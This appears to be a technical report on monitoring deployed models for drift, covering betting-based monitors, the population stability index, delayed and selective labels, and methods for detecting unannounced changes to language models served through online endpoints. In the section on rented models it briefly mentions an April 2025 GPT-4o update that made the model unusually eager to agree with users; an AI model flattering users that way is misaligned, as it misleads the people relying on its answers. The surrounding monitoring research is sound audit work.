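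In a test on medical-expenditure data, Prinster and colleagues introduced a harmless shift after 500 of 3,000 cases. The basic martingale raised an unnecessary alarm, but WATCH did not. When the changes were harmful, WATCH detected them after an average of 116, 173 and 190 cases in three datasets. An earlier betting method by Podkopaev and Ramdas, which tracks errors directly, took between 537 and 803. The basic martingale was as fast as WATCH, so the benefit of the adjustment is fewer unnecessary alarms, not faster detection. Prinster and colleagues also tested a version that controls only the average run length, and it took 102 to 156 cases.

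In a later revision of the paper, Prinster and colleagues corrected a theorem behind the guarantee after finding a gap in it with the help of the AI model Claude Opus 5. The theorem now requires that any shift not depend on the order of past cases, a condition their experiments already met. An auditor who relies on such a guarantee should record which version of the method the software implements.

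Farran's PITMonitor uses ranks to monitor calibration. Suppose a model predicts a probability for every possible length of a patient's stay. For each patient, the software records how much of that probability lay below the actual length. If the model is well calibrated, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. PITMonitor bets that their distribution will change, so it can detect that a model has become overconfident even if its accuracy is the same. It also raises alarms when calibration improves, and it does not detect that a model was badly calibrated from the start, so the hospital still needs to validate the model first.

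Farran ran 10,000 simulations, each with 2,500 cases before the change and 2,500 after. PITMonitor raised false alarms in 3.8% of them and detected the change in all the others, with an average delay of 77 cases for an abrupt change and 189 for a gradual one. ADWIN, an existing detector with a self-adjusting window, did better in these simulations. It raised false alarms in 0.9% of runs and took 27 cases to detect either kind of change. Unlike PITMonitor, however, ADWIN has no lifetime guarantee on false alarms, and 2,500 stable cases are too few to show how it would behave over years.

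PITMonitor also estimates when a change began. The estimate was off by an average of about one case for abrupt changes and seven for gradual ones. It would help a hospital choose which past decisions to review.

### Changes after a long stable period

A fixed bet loses money while the system works well. Suppose the nurse checks 4,000 reasons, a little over a year's work, while exactly 5% are wrong, and the error rate then rises to 10%. With the fixed bet from the earlier example, the stake will typically have shrunk so much by then that it takes about 3,400 more cases, instead of 145, to reach 20.

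Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, solve this by dividing the starting stake into portions. They start betting one portion with the first case, another with the second, and so on, and each keeps its value until its turn. Whenever the change comes, some portion is about to be bet. Later portions are smaller and have to grow more, but the lifetime guarantee still holds because the portions add up to 1. In the nurse's example, if the hospital used their division and knew the right bet, it would need fewer than 800 cases after the change.

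Liu and colleagues prove that any method limiting the lifetime probability of a false alarm must take longer to detect a change when the stable period before it is longer, but the delay need only grow with the logarithm of that period's length. Methods that control the average run length, such as CUSUM, don't have this growing delay.

The method uses a conditional conformal martingale, which ranks every new case against a fixed reference set. Basic conformal martingales add each new case to the reference set, so cases added after a shift soon make the shifted data look normal. A fixed set avoids this, but it is only a sample of normal cases, so the software has to make a small deduction from every bet to allow for sampling error.

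In their test on photographs, 8,000 clean images preceded the corrupted ones. With 1,000 reference images, the median delay was 51 images, compared with 245 for the previous conditional method. Both methods kept false alarms below the permitted 5%. The test needed no labels because it scored each image by how uncertain the classifier was. An alarm therefore showed only that the scores had changed, so someone would still have to check whether errors had increased.

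| Method | What an alarm means | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Timans and colleagues | The error rate has exceeded its limit | For every case used |
| Zhang and colleagues | The average error since the start has exceeded its limit | For a small share of cases |
| WATCH | Results differ from earlier ones in a way that the change in inputs does not explain | For every case used |
| PITMonitor | Calibration has changed, for better or worse | For every case used |
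| Liu and colleagues | The monitored score has changed | None, if the score uses only inputs |

The first method fits an audit best because it compares the system with a written limit. The others are more useful as triggers for a closer look. Choosing which quantity to monitor is a separate decision. All five tests used stored or simulated data. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that nobody had yet applied guarantees of this kind to judging evidence for AI governance.

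### Late and selective labels

A monitor that relies on labels can't respond to a decline in performance until the labels arrive. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested an alarm for falling precision in a mental-health model. The alarm came soon after performance declined when labels were immediate, but it never came within the simulated period when labels were delayed by months or years, as is realistic for mental-health outcomes.

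Late labels don't invalidate the betting guarantee as long as the lateness is unrelated to the outcomes. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves this for a monitor that processes labels in the order they arrive and fixes its bet before each batch. The condition may not hold for the intensive-care model. If a patient the model rated low-risk goes to intensive care after six hours, the hospital knows about the error immediately, but it has to wait the full 24 hours to confirm a correct low-risk prediction. Errors therefore arrive first, and the model can look worse than it is. The hospital can avoid this by waiting 24 hours after each prediction before entering it into the monitor.

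Selective labels are harder to correct. If nurses check mainly the reasons that look suspicious, they might find 15% wrong when the true rate is 5%, and the monitor would raise an alarm because of how they chose what to check. If they follow up only patients on the list, they will never find the patients it missed. Even a small random sample removes both biases, while more data selected the same way removes neither.

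### Interventions that change the outcome

Timans and colleagues cite an argument by van Amsterdam and others that an effective model should change the world it makes predictions about. This makes its errors hard to count. Suppose the ward model lists 100 patients, of whom 25 would need intensive care without extra attention. The team treats the listed patients early and prevents ten of the transfers. The records then show only 15 true cases, below the required one in five, so the monitor raises an alarm because the model helped prevent transfers.

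The false-alarm guarantee doesn't protect against this, because the recorded error rate really has passed its limit. The hospital could record what staff did for each patient and have a clinician review the listed patients who never went to intensive care. It could also monitor an outcome that treatment affects less, such as whether the patient's condition justified a review. Both options replace an objective label with a judgement, so the hospital should check how often its reviewers agree.

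### Many metrics at once

The guarantee of Timans and colleagues applies to each metric separately. If a hospital monitors 20 independent metrics and allows each a 5% lifetime chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm can reach 64%. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* tested 22 input variables at every step, and random variation set off alerts even before any drift occurred.

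The hospital can restore an overall limit of 5% by raising the alarm level for each metric from 20 to 400. In the nurse's example, this doubles the wait from 145 cases to 290. Alternatively, the hospital can average the 20 stakes and raise an alarm when the average reaches 20. If only one metric deviates, its stake still has to reach about 400, but if several deviate, their stakes can trigger the alarm at lower levels. The average is valid even if the metrics are related, provided that the software updates them all from the same stream of cases. The average doesn't identify which metric caused the alarm, so someone has to check the individual stakes afterwards.

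### Gradual change and clustered errors

Gradual change produces weak evidence at first. Suppose the share of wrong reasons rises steadily from 5% to 10% over 1,000 cases. Even if the software always made the best possible bet, it would need about 730 cases to raise an alarm, and by then the share would be 8.7%. Liu and colleagues' theory covers only a single jump to a new, stable state, although their experiments include gradual drift. PITMonitor took 1,919 cases on average to detect a change that began in a small part of the data and spread in stages.

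The guarantees can also fail when errors cluster. The betting formula assumes that the expected error, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds the limit. A hospital with 4% wrong reasons on weekdays and 7% at weekends averages less than 5%, but it breaks this assumption every weekend. Software that learned the pattern could win its weekend bets and raise an alarm, even though the hospital's monthly average is within the limit. The hospital should therefore state in the specification the period over which it averages errors, and make each bet on a whole week's average.

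*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) found that the response triggered by a betting monitor did damage on real streams of forecasts, which did not meet the monitor's assumptions. Switching detectors would not have solved the problem, because a different family of betting detectors, run on the same recorded data, raised alarms in 135 of 135 runs at every threshold tested. The paper recommends publishing a detector's alarm rate on clean data alongside any claim about its guarantee. An auditor can ask for the same test before relying on a monitor, by having the hospital replay several months of data in which independent checks found no deviation and count the alarms.

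## Which signals reveal drift in prediction models

A control chart or a betting monitor can track almost any number a hospital records, and the choice of number determines which deviations the monitor can detect. There are seven main candidates for a prediction model. Some are available as soon as enough patients have arrived, while others require labels.

| Signal | What it measures on the ward | When it is available | What it misses |
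|---|---|---|---|
| Input distribution | Whether ages, readings and missing values resemble those of a reference period | At once | Concept drift |
| Output distribution | Whether the model gives high and low scores as often as before | At once | Concept drift; input changes whose effects on the scores cancel out |
| Confidence | How sure the model is of its predictions | At once | Confident mistakes |
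| Calibration | Whether about 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% go to intensive care | After labels arrive | Poor ranking of patients |
| Error on labelled cases | Missed patients and false flags | After labels arrive | Problems in small groups; cases that nobody labels |
| Error by subgroup | The same errors for women, men or patients over 80 | Later still for small groups | Groups that nobody thought to define |
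| User overrides | How often staff disagree with the list | Within hours | Mistakes that staff share or don't notice |

### Concept drift without a change in inputs

Suppose the ward treats 1,000 patients a month. The model lists 100 of them, and 30 of those go to intensive care. Another 15 who were not on the list also go there, so the model catches 30 of 45, or 67%. Then a new strain of an infection arrives that makes some patients with near-normal readings deteriorate within hours. The readings look the same, so the model produces the same scores and list, and signals based on inputs, scores or confidence don't change. But 30 unlisted patients a month now go to intensive care, and the catch rate drops to 30 of 60, or 50%, below the required 60%.

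*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) used 1.37 million loans from the lender Lending Club to test four monitors that need no labels. The monitors responded when Solozobov altered the borrowers' data, but all four readings stayed exactly the same when only the relation between that data and repayment changed. Nothing the monitors measured had changed, so adjusting their thresholds would not have helped. This matters a great deal in lending, where Solozobov puts the wait for labels at 12 to 36 months.

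Auditors can't rely on input changes to reveal real concept drift, although it often changes some inputs too. In the simulated mental-health model of *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, but tests on the three most influential inputs found no shift.

Data drift can also be harmless. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a sepsis model whose patients become younger. Suppose the hospital opens a separate ward for older patients, and the share of patients over 70 on the original ward falls from 50% to 20%. If the model is equally accurate at all ages, it still catches the same share of sepsis cases.

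### The population stability index

Banks commonly measure such changes with the population stability index, or PSI. An analyst divides cases into bins, such as age bands, and compares the share p of cases in each bin during a reference period with the share q now:

PSI = Σ (q − p) × ln(q/p)

If half the patients used to be over 70 and 60% are now, the result is

(0.6 − 0.5) × ln(0.6/0.5) + (0.4 − 0.5) × ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.018 + 0.022 = 0.04

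*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the usual thresholds for the population stability index (PSI) to a 1994 work by Lewis. A PSI below 0.10 requires no action, a PSI between 0.10 and 0.25 requires investigation, and a higher PSI may require a new model. A shift from a 50/50 split to a 60/40 split gives a PSI of about 0.04, so it requires no action.

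These thresholds can't measure harm, because the formula includes neither the model's predictions nor the patients' outcomes. The new ward for older patients produces a PSI of 0.42, which is high enough to suggest rebuilding the model even though it works as well as before. Suppose instead that the model catches 80% of the younger patients who go to intensive care but only 44% of the older ones. If older patients' share of this group rises from 50% to 60%, the overall catch rate falls from 62% to 58%, which breaches the model's specification even though the PSI is only 0.04.

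The index also depends on sample size. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, give its distribution when nothing has changed. With B bins and samples of n and m cases, the average is about (B − 1)(1/n + 1/m). If 50 patients are compared with a very large reference group using ten bins, the index therefore averages about 0.18 even when nothing has changed. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least 400 cases in each sample for a significance test.

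Potgieter and colleagues object that a population stability index (PSI) threshold of 0.25 gives false alarms in small samples and misses moderate shifts in larger ones. In their simulations with ten bins and 50 cases, the PSI was at least 0.25 in 24% of trials even though nothing had changed. With 500 cases and a true PSI of 0.1, it almost never reached 0.25. The second objection is weaker, because Lewis's range for investigation only begins at 0.1.

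False alarms become more common when a hospital monitors many inputs. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on a public dataset with 14 inputs and no drift, and counted an alarm when PSI exceeded 0.2. With 50 cases a day, there was a false alarm every day. With 150 cases there were about 12 false alarms over the 30 days, and with 200 there were fewer than two. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, averaged less than one false alarm at every batch size. It also detected real shifts best, but Singh shifted only age, which suits a test that examines inputs one by one.

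A better threshold would be based on how much change the hospital can tolerate. Potgieter and colleagues propose testing whether any bin's share has moved by more than a chosen amount, such as five percentage points. The hospital can derive that amount from its own error rates. With catch rates of 80% for younger patients and 44% for older ones, the overall rate stays above 60% until older patients make up about 56% of those who go to intensive care. Unlike the 0.25 threshold, an alarm at 56% would be tied to harm, as long as the two catch rates hold.

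### Whether changed inputs or outputs predict harm

Early research mainly tested whether a detector could find a shift. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) added noise, rotations and other changes to images of digits and everyday objects. Comparing the classifier's output probabilities before and after the changes worked best overall. This method detected 47% of the shifts with 100 images and 70% with 1,000, compared with 36% and 54% for tests on the raw pixels. Photographs taken from new angles set off the detector but did not reduce the classifier's accuracy.

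Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group near Toronto, taken before and after the arrival of COVID-19. A detector that combined images with model outputs registered the change after a delay, while the classifier's AUROC barely moved. They conclude that performance is a poor proxy for data drift. Auditors usually need to know the reverse, whether drift indicates a change in performance. In this study it was a poor guide, at least to performance averaged across diagnoses.

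Their detector also needed a lot of data. With 4,000 images in each sample, it found an excess of men once the team had replaced 40% of one sample with images of male patients, but with 500 images it never found the excess. Its sensitivity also varied with patients' age. Replacing 5% of the sample with patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but for patients over 65 it took 30%.

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested whether signals that don't require labelled data predict a loss of accuracy. They altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as changing the brightness or adding blur, and gave them to two classifiers. One monitor tracked the classifiers' internal representation, the numbers a network computes just before its final step, and raised an alarm in 97% of cases. Another tracked the output scores and raised an alarm in 52%.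 Both monitors had false-alarm rates of 3% to 7% on unaltered images.

The team then changed the internal numbers only in directions that don't affect the final step, so every output stayed the same. The first monitor raised an alarm in all six trials, and the second in none. An alarm based on a network's internal numbers can therefore correctly signal a change that doesn't affect any patient.

The next test was whether the signals could predict the size of the harm, measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes. A baseline that always predicted the average deterioration was off by 0.0148, while a prediction based on the shift in average output probabilities was off by 0.0068. Signals from the internal representation did no better than the baseline.

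The order reversed for loss of AUROC, where the movement in average probabilities had a 63% larger error than the baseline and one of the internal signals had a 43% smaller error. AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so adding the same amount to every score moves the average without changing AUROC. A hospital should therefore choose its early signal according to the measure in its specification.

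These results come from artificial alterations, and both classifiers fell short of the study's own quality standard, but two better models showed the same contrast between internal changes and harm. The predictions would also be hard to reproduce in practice because they relied on earlier alterations whose harm was already known, and most hospitals have no such collection of past failures.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

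Unlabelled data can also be used to estimate accuracy itself. If a classifier is 90% confident on average and its confidence is well calibrated, about 90% of its answers should be right. But drift can damage calibration as well as accuracy. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports one test on altered photographs in which estimates from uncorrected confidence were wrong by about 40 percentage points on average, compared with 8.5 for the best corrected method.

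*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes one such correction, which uses labelled cases to set a confidence threshold. Suppose a model was right on 85% of last year's cases. The analyst finds the confidence level that the model exceeded in 85% of those cases. If the model exceeds that level in only 78% of this month's cases, its estimated accuracy for the month is 78%.

An error of 8.5 points is still too large for a ward model whose true catch rate is 65% and whose lower limit is 60%. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that such estimation methods commonly assume a stable relation between inputs and correct answers, so they fail under concept drift. Zhang and colleagues add that label-free monitors with false-alarm guarantees need assumptions about the model's calibration that are hard to check. A hospital can use a confidence-based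 estimate to decide where to look first, but not to show that the model meets its specification.

### Labelled errors, calibration and subgroups

Errors measured against labelled outcomes show most closely whether a model still meets its specification, and they tend to increase with time alone. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) combined four types of model with 32 datasets on weather, hospital delays, flights and share prices. For each combination, they simulated 20,000 deployments, training on one year of data and testing at a later date. Quality declined over time in 91% of the 128 combinations.

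That figure includes slow declines as well as sudden ones. The decline depended on the model as well as the data. On one dataset, a neural network worked well for a year and then deteriorated, while a simple regression stayed accurate. Vela and colleagues conclude that data drift alone can't determine when to check a model. In some cases, the typical error hardly changed while the gap between good and bad results widened. A monitor should therefore track the worst quarter of errors as well as the average.

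For the ward model, labels arrive within days, but transfers to intensive care are rare. In the infection example, there are 60 transfers in the first month with the new strain. The fall in the catch rate from 67% to 50% is then about 2.7 times the standard error, which is fairly clear evidence. Calibration can show the problem sooner. If the model's probabilities used to be accurate, they predict 15 transfers among the unlisted patients in that month. The hospital counts 30, which is nearly four standard deviations too many. After two weeks, the excess is already as strong a signal as the fall in the catch rate after a month.

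Calibration isn't enough by itself. A model that gave every patient the ward's average risk would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help anyone choose which patients to review.

Averages can also hide a failure in a small group. If patients over 80 account for a tenth of transfers and their catch rate falls from 60% to 30%, the overall rate drops by only three points. Checking each group separately is slower, because collecting the same number of labels from a tenth of the patients takes ten times as long. Kore and colleagues found a similar trade-off when scoring diagnoses. When they changed the mix of hospital sites, average scores moved by less than 3%, while scores for individual diagnoses moved more but were noisy.

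Input monitoring can show that a labelled sample has stopped being representative. Suppose a hospital labels 90 men and 10 women each month to match its patients, and the model errs on 8% of men and 20% of women. The sample gives an error rate of about 9%. If women become 90% of patients and nobody changes the sample, it will still give 9% when the true rate is 19%.

Labels may also be available only for a selected group of cases. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) examines intensive-care records in which an outcome is known only if a clinician ordered the relevant laboratory test. It finds that when testing is selective and patients also differ between hospitals, correcting for only one of these problems can misrepresent performance.

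WATCH also monitors the inputs because a rise in errors alone doesn't show what caused it. *What Changed?* (2026) tested detectors on artificial data streams, after adjusting their settings where possible to avoid false alarms on stable data. The detectors that tracked errors still raised alarms when only the inputs had changed. The benchmark counts these alarms as mistakes because they imply that the model needs retraining, but in an audit a real rise in errors always warrants an alarm. A detector that tracked only inputs missed every case of concept drift. The paper's own monitor, which tracks both, was the only one with no false alarms, no misses and a correct diagnosis each time. The test was small, with ten runs of each stream.

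### Overrides by staff

A nurse overrides the ward model by dismissing a listed patient or by calling the intensive-care team for an unlisted one. Among the early signals, only overrides can reveal concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged, because nurses notice things that are never entered into the model. With the new infection, calls for unlisted patients would probably rise within days.

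There is little evidence for this signal. Solozobov lists related measures, such as the volume of manual reviews, but cites only industry rules of thumb for them. Testing them would have required a live system instead of stored loan records.

Overrides also vary for reasons unrelated to the model, such as new staff or a busy week. A low rate can be a bad sign, because nurses stop correcting the list when they trust it too much or have started to ignore it. The hospital could tell these cases apart by asking a nurse to assess a few randomly chosen patients each day before seeing their scores. It should also count dismissals and extra calls separately, because they correspond to different errors.

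### From a warning to a response

The best early warning comes from monitoring inputs, including missing values, together with output scores and overrides. The hospital can confirm drift only by checking error rates, calibration and results for each subgroup on labelled cases. Concept drift may not affect any early signal except perhaps overrides, so the hospital should keep labelling a small random sample of cases even when the early signals look normal.

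After a warning, the first step is to rule out a broken data feed, which takes hours. The second is to label more cases. Rabanser and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell new cases from old ones, then labelled the cases it rated most likely to be new. They needed to label only 0.1% to 1% of the cases to judge whether a shift was harmful. Labelling patients chosen this way would show the hospital where the problem is, but these are the most unusual patients, so it still needs the random sample to calculate a catch rate.

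| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Inputs changed, but outputs and overrides did not | Check instruments, data feeds and patient mix; adjust the labelled sample |
| Outputs or overrides changed | Label more cases now; consider extra review of patients in the meantime |
| Labels show that the model meets its specification | Record the change and adopt a new reference period |
| Labels show a breach that began with an update | Roll back to the previous version |
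| Labels show a breach caused by faulty data | Repair the feed and review the decisions it affected |
| Labels show a breach caused by concept drift | Increase human review, then retrain and validate again |
| Labels show a breach that nobody can explain | Restrict or suspend use and start a full audit |

The new reference period keeps old drift from triggering alarms indefinitely. In Solozobov's test, the reference stayed fixed for years, and ordinary changes among borrowers eventually pushed the combined warning score to its maximum. Replacing the reference automatically every month would let small losses add up unnoticed, as in the earlier example of five retrainings. Replacing it only after labels show compliance avoids both problems.

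Badea and colleagues would likewise investigate an alarm from the model's internal representation, but they would recalibrate or roll back only with evidence from outputs or labels, or under a rule agreed in advance. Rollback is often the wrong remedy because it reverses a bad update but doesn't correct data drift, after which the previous version receives the same changed inputs.

Automatic retraining is even riskier. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) generated 500 artificial data streams of each type, each with one abrupt change, and reset the model whenever a detector raised an alarm. Frequent false alarms made the models worse in nearly every combination of model and detector. A hospital that retrained its model on all its past data would lose less than one that started from scratch, but it would still replace a validated version with an untested one.

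Waiting for confirmation also has a cost. If a real deviation does $1.2 million of harm a year, as assumed earlier for the ward model, waiting a month costs $100,000. If one warning in four is real, the expected cost is $25,000. A temporary precaution that would prevent most of the harm, such as having a nurse review patients just below the threshold, is worth taking at once if it costs clearly less than $25,000.

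A full audit is also justified when routine labelling uncovers a breach that the hospital should have detected through the early signals. The hospital then has reason to doubt its monitoring as well as its model, and the people who run the monitoring are badly placed to judge their own work.

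## Detecting unannounced changes in language models served online

The hospital knows which version of its own ward model is running, but if it rents the language model that writes a reason next to each name on the list, it knows much less about that model. The hospital's software sends each request to an endpoint, an internet address where a provider runs the model, and gets text back. To rely on an earlier audit, the hospital needs to know that the provider still serves the model the auditor assessed.

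With ordinary software, the auditor could check for changes by comparing fingerprints, as in continuous certification. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that a rented model's name offers no such check. The provider can change the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), standing prompt, safety filters or hardware without changing the name. GPT-4o kept its name in April 2025 when an OpenAI update made it unusually eager to agree with its users, and again when the company reversed the update within four days.

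Dated versions, which providers offer as fixed, are only a partial solution. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same request 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names, four of them dated. Each response included a code for the configuration that produced it. Even the dated version that varied least returned 37 different codes. The codes therefore can't be used to identify a model, but their variation doesn't show that the model's behaviour changed, because OpenAI does not publish exactly what the codes mean and new hardware alone might produce a new one.

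An auditor therefore has to compare behaviour, which is difficult because language models choose words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently twice. Averaging over many questions helps, but it is expensive to repeat. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions a project that ran a standard set of tests on five models four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

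### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

The best-known early evidence of changing behaviour comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%. OpenAI offered the versions under separate dates, so the study measured the effect of known updates and did not have to detect hidden ones.

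Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less able. The commentary *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that the first version of the study had tested only prime numbers. When the critics tried composite numbers, the March model nearly always answered "prime" and the June model "composite", so both seemed to be guessing. Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers, and the March model still scored 84%. But the critics' composite numbers were harder, because they had excluded those with small factors, whereas more than half of all composite numbers in the study's range are even. The March model may have identified the easy ones and guessed at the rest.

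The objection about programming is stronger. The June model put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. With the extra text removed, 70% of its programs passed, compared with 52% in March. GPT-4 had become better at programming but worse at following the instruction to return only code. A person copying the code into an editor would hardly notice the marks, but an automatic system that ran it directly would fail.

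### Model equality testing

A benchmark can miss a change that leaves the average score the same. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares the answers themselves. The auditor sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the model, collects about ten answers per prompt from each, and counts the positions at which two answers match.

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at 20 positions on average, and so do two from the endpoint, but an answer from one matches an answer from the other at only 14. The distance between the two sources is then

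20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12

If both were the same model, the distance would be zero on average. The auditor can use a permutation test to check whether a distance of 12 could be due to chance. Software pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups and recomputes the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 1% of these splits give a distance of 12 or more, the auditor can conclude that the sources differ, with a 1% risk of a false alarm.

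In simulations with 25 prompts, the test detected alterations in a median of 77% of trials. One such alteration was quantisation, in which a provider stores the weights less precisely to save money. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, using Meta's published weights as the trusted copy. Each audit cost less than $1. They flagged 11 endpoints, some of which were as far from Meta's weights as a different model would have been.

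A large distance between two endpoints did not always mean worse answers. On programming tasks, distance explained only about 39% of the variation in the difference in their accuracy. The test also needs a trusted copy of the model. Outsiders don't have one for a closed model, so they can only compare its answers with its earlier ones.

### Log-probability tracking

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found a much cheaper comparison. Before producing each token (a word or part of one), a language model computes a probability for every possible token. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the text. One such response contains far more information than the chosen token alone.

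The auditor sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token, along with the log probabilities of the possible tokens. These vary slightly even if nothing has changed, because they depend on the hardware and on the other requests that the server is processing. The auditor therefore repeats the request many times, averages each token's log probability, and later collects a second set of averages in the same way. Suppose the averages correspond to a probability that falls from 50% to 40% for one token and rises from 10% to 20% for another. The averages then differ by 0.22 and 0.69, and the test statistic is the mean of these differences, 0.46. The auditor then uses a permutation test to check whether chance could explain a difference that large.

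The TinyChange benchmark was built to measure how small a change the method can detect. It contains 58 altered versions of each of five open models, 290 in all. Some were trained for between 1 and 512 extra steps, and others had random noise added to their weights or some weights removed. The score is the AUROC, which here is the chance that an altered model gets a higher test statistic than an unaltered one.

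| Method | What it sends | AUROC | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | The letter "x" | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra quiz | 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 25 prompts with longer answers | 0.670 | $146 |

The first two methods differ much more clearly in cost than in accuracy, where their 95% confidence intervals overlap widely. The new method did detect much smaller changes of some kinds. It reliably detected when about one weight in 1,000 was missing, while the quiz did so only when one in 16 was missing, and model equality testing only when half were. All three had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of extra training that changes a model very little.

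The costs are based on sending each prompt once an hour at the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each test in the benchmark compared ten responses per prompt with ten others, so collecting a new set at this rate takes ten hours. Detecting a change at the $0.14 cost therefore takes several hours or more.

### Tracking 189 endpoints

The team also sent hourly requests to 189 real endpoints for more than four months in 2025. An hourly permutation test at the 5% level would have given about 440 false alarms per endpoint a year, so they instead compared each day's responses with the previous day's and counted a change only if the test statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints.

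| Provider | Endpoints | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 11 | 0.8 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Nebius | 36 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Lambda | 18 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI, Hyperbolic and DeepSeek | 28 | 0 | 0 |

No provider confirmed any of the 37 changes. When the team asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The causes of the 37 large, sudden shifts in output are therefore unknown. At one Chutes endpoint, the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them changed, which suggests a minor change in how the software converts text.

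The zeros are also weak evidence of stability. A statistic of 1.0 means the probabilities have typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, so the survey could have missed small updates that the same method detected in the laboratory. All but three of the suspected changes involved models whose weights are public. Anyone can inspect the original weights of these models, but that doesn't guarantee that a provider serves them unaltered.

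### Endpoints that return only text

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting changes in models whose endpoints don't return log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, returned them. The method uses "border inputs", prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost equally probable. At temperature zero, a setting that makes a model choose its most probable token, most prompts always produce the same first token, but a border input sometimes produces one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model's weights can make it produce the same one every time.

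To find border inputs, the auditor sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. Later, the auditor sends five of these prompts three times each. If the model is still evenly split between two answers on a prompt, all three answers will match a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about one in 1,000, so five sets of identical answers would be strong evidence that the model has changed.

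On an enlarged TinyChange, the method reached an AUROC of 0.9 with a full set of 15 requests every hour, at a cost of $2.20 a year. The best text-only alternative needed $67 to reach 0.88. The team found border inputs at 78% of 131 endpoints. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger model. This is stronger confirmation than any in the earlier survey, but it covers only one of the eight changes.

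Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, use the same prompts for every model, so they don't need to search for new ones after each change. Each check takes 800 short requests, and their software accumulates evidence from one check to the next, much like the betting monitors described earlier. In trials, it detected a new model version, different serving software and quantisation at the first check after the change, but took 18 checks to detect a small change in temperature.

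Both methods compare an endpoint with its own past. As *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) notes about border inputs, this doesn't establish which model the endpoint served at the start. If the provider had already substituted a cheaper model, the monitor would detect no change. The auditor should therefore record the baseline from the model under assessment, during the assessment.

Identifying a model from its text alone is possible but less reliable. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100. Models have strong and distinctive favourites, so the pattern of answers helps to identify them. Collecting the data cost about $0.21 per model. With the full set of questions and a threshold chosen to make the two error rates equal, the check accepted 7.3% of false identities and rejected 7.3% of true ones. At those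 rates, if ten of 1,000 endpoints served the wrong model, an auditor would catch about nine of them and wrongly suspect about 72 honest ones. The check is therefore reliable enough for choosing which endpoints to investigate, but not for accusing a provider.

### When a change is a violation

An alarm from any of these methods shows at most that the model's output has changed. An auditor needs separate evidence to determine whether the model now violates its specification. In December 2025, the monitor built by Leshin and colleagues raised an alarm at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. The alarm was correct, but nobody reported that the answers had become worse.

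| | Output meets the specification | Output violates the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Model unchanged | Normal service | The hospital's notes have changed, or the first audit missed a fault |
| Model changed | New hardware; an update that improves the answers | An update that adds formatting where the specification requires only code |

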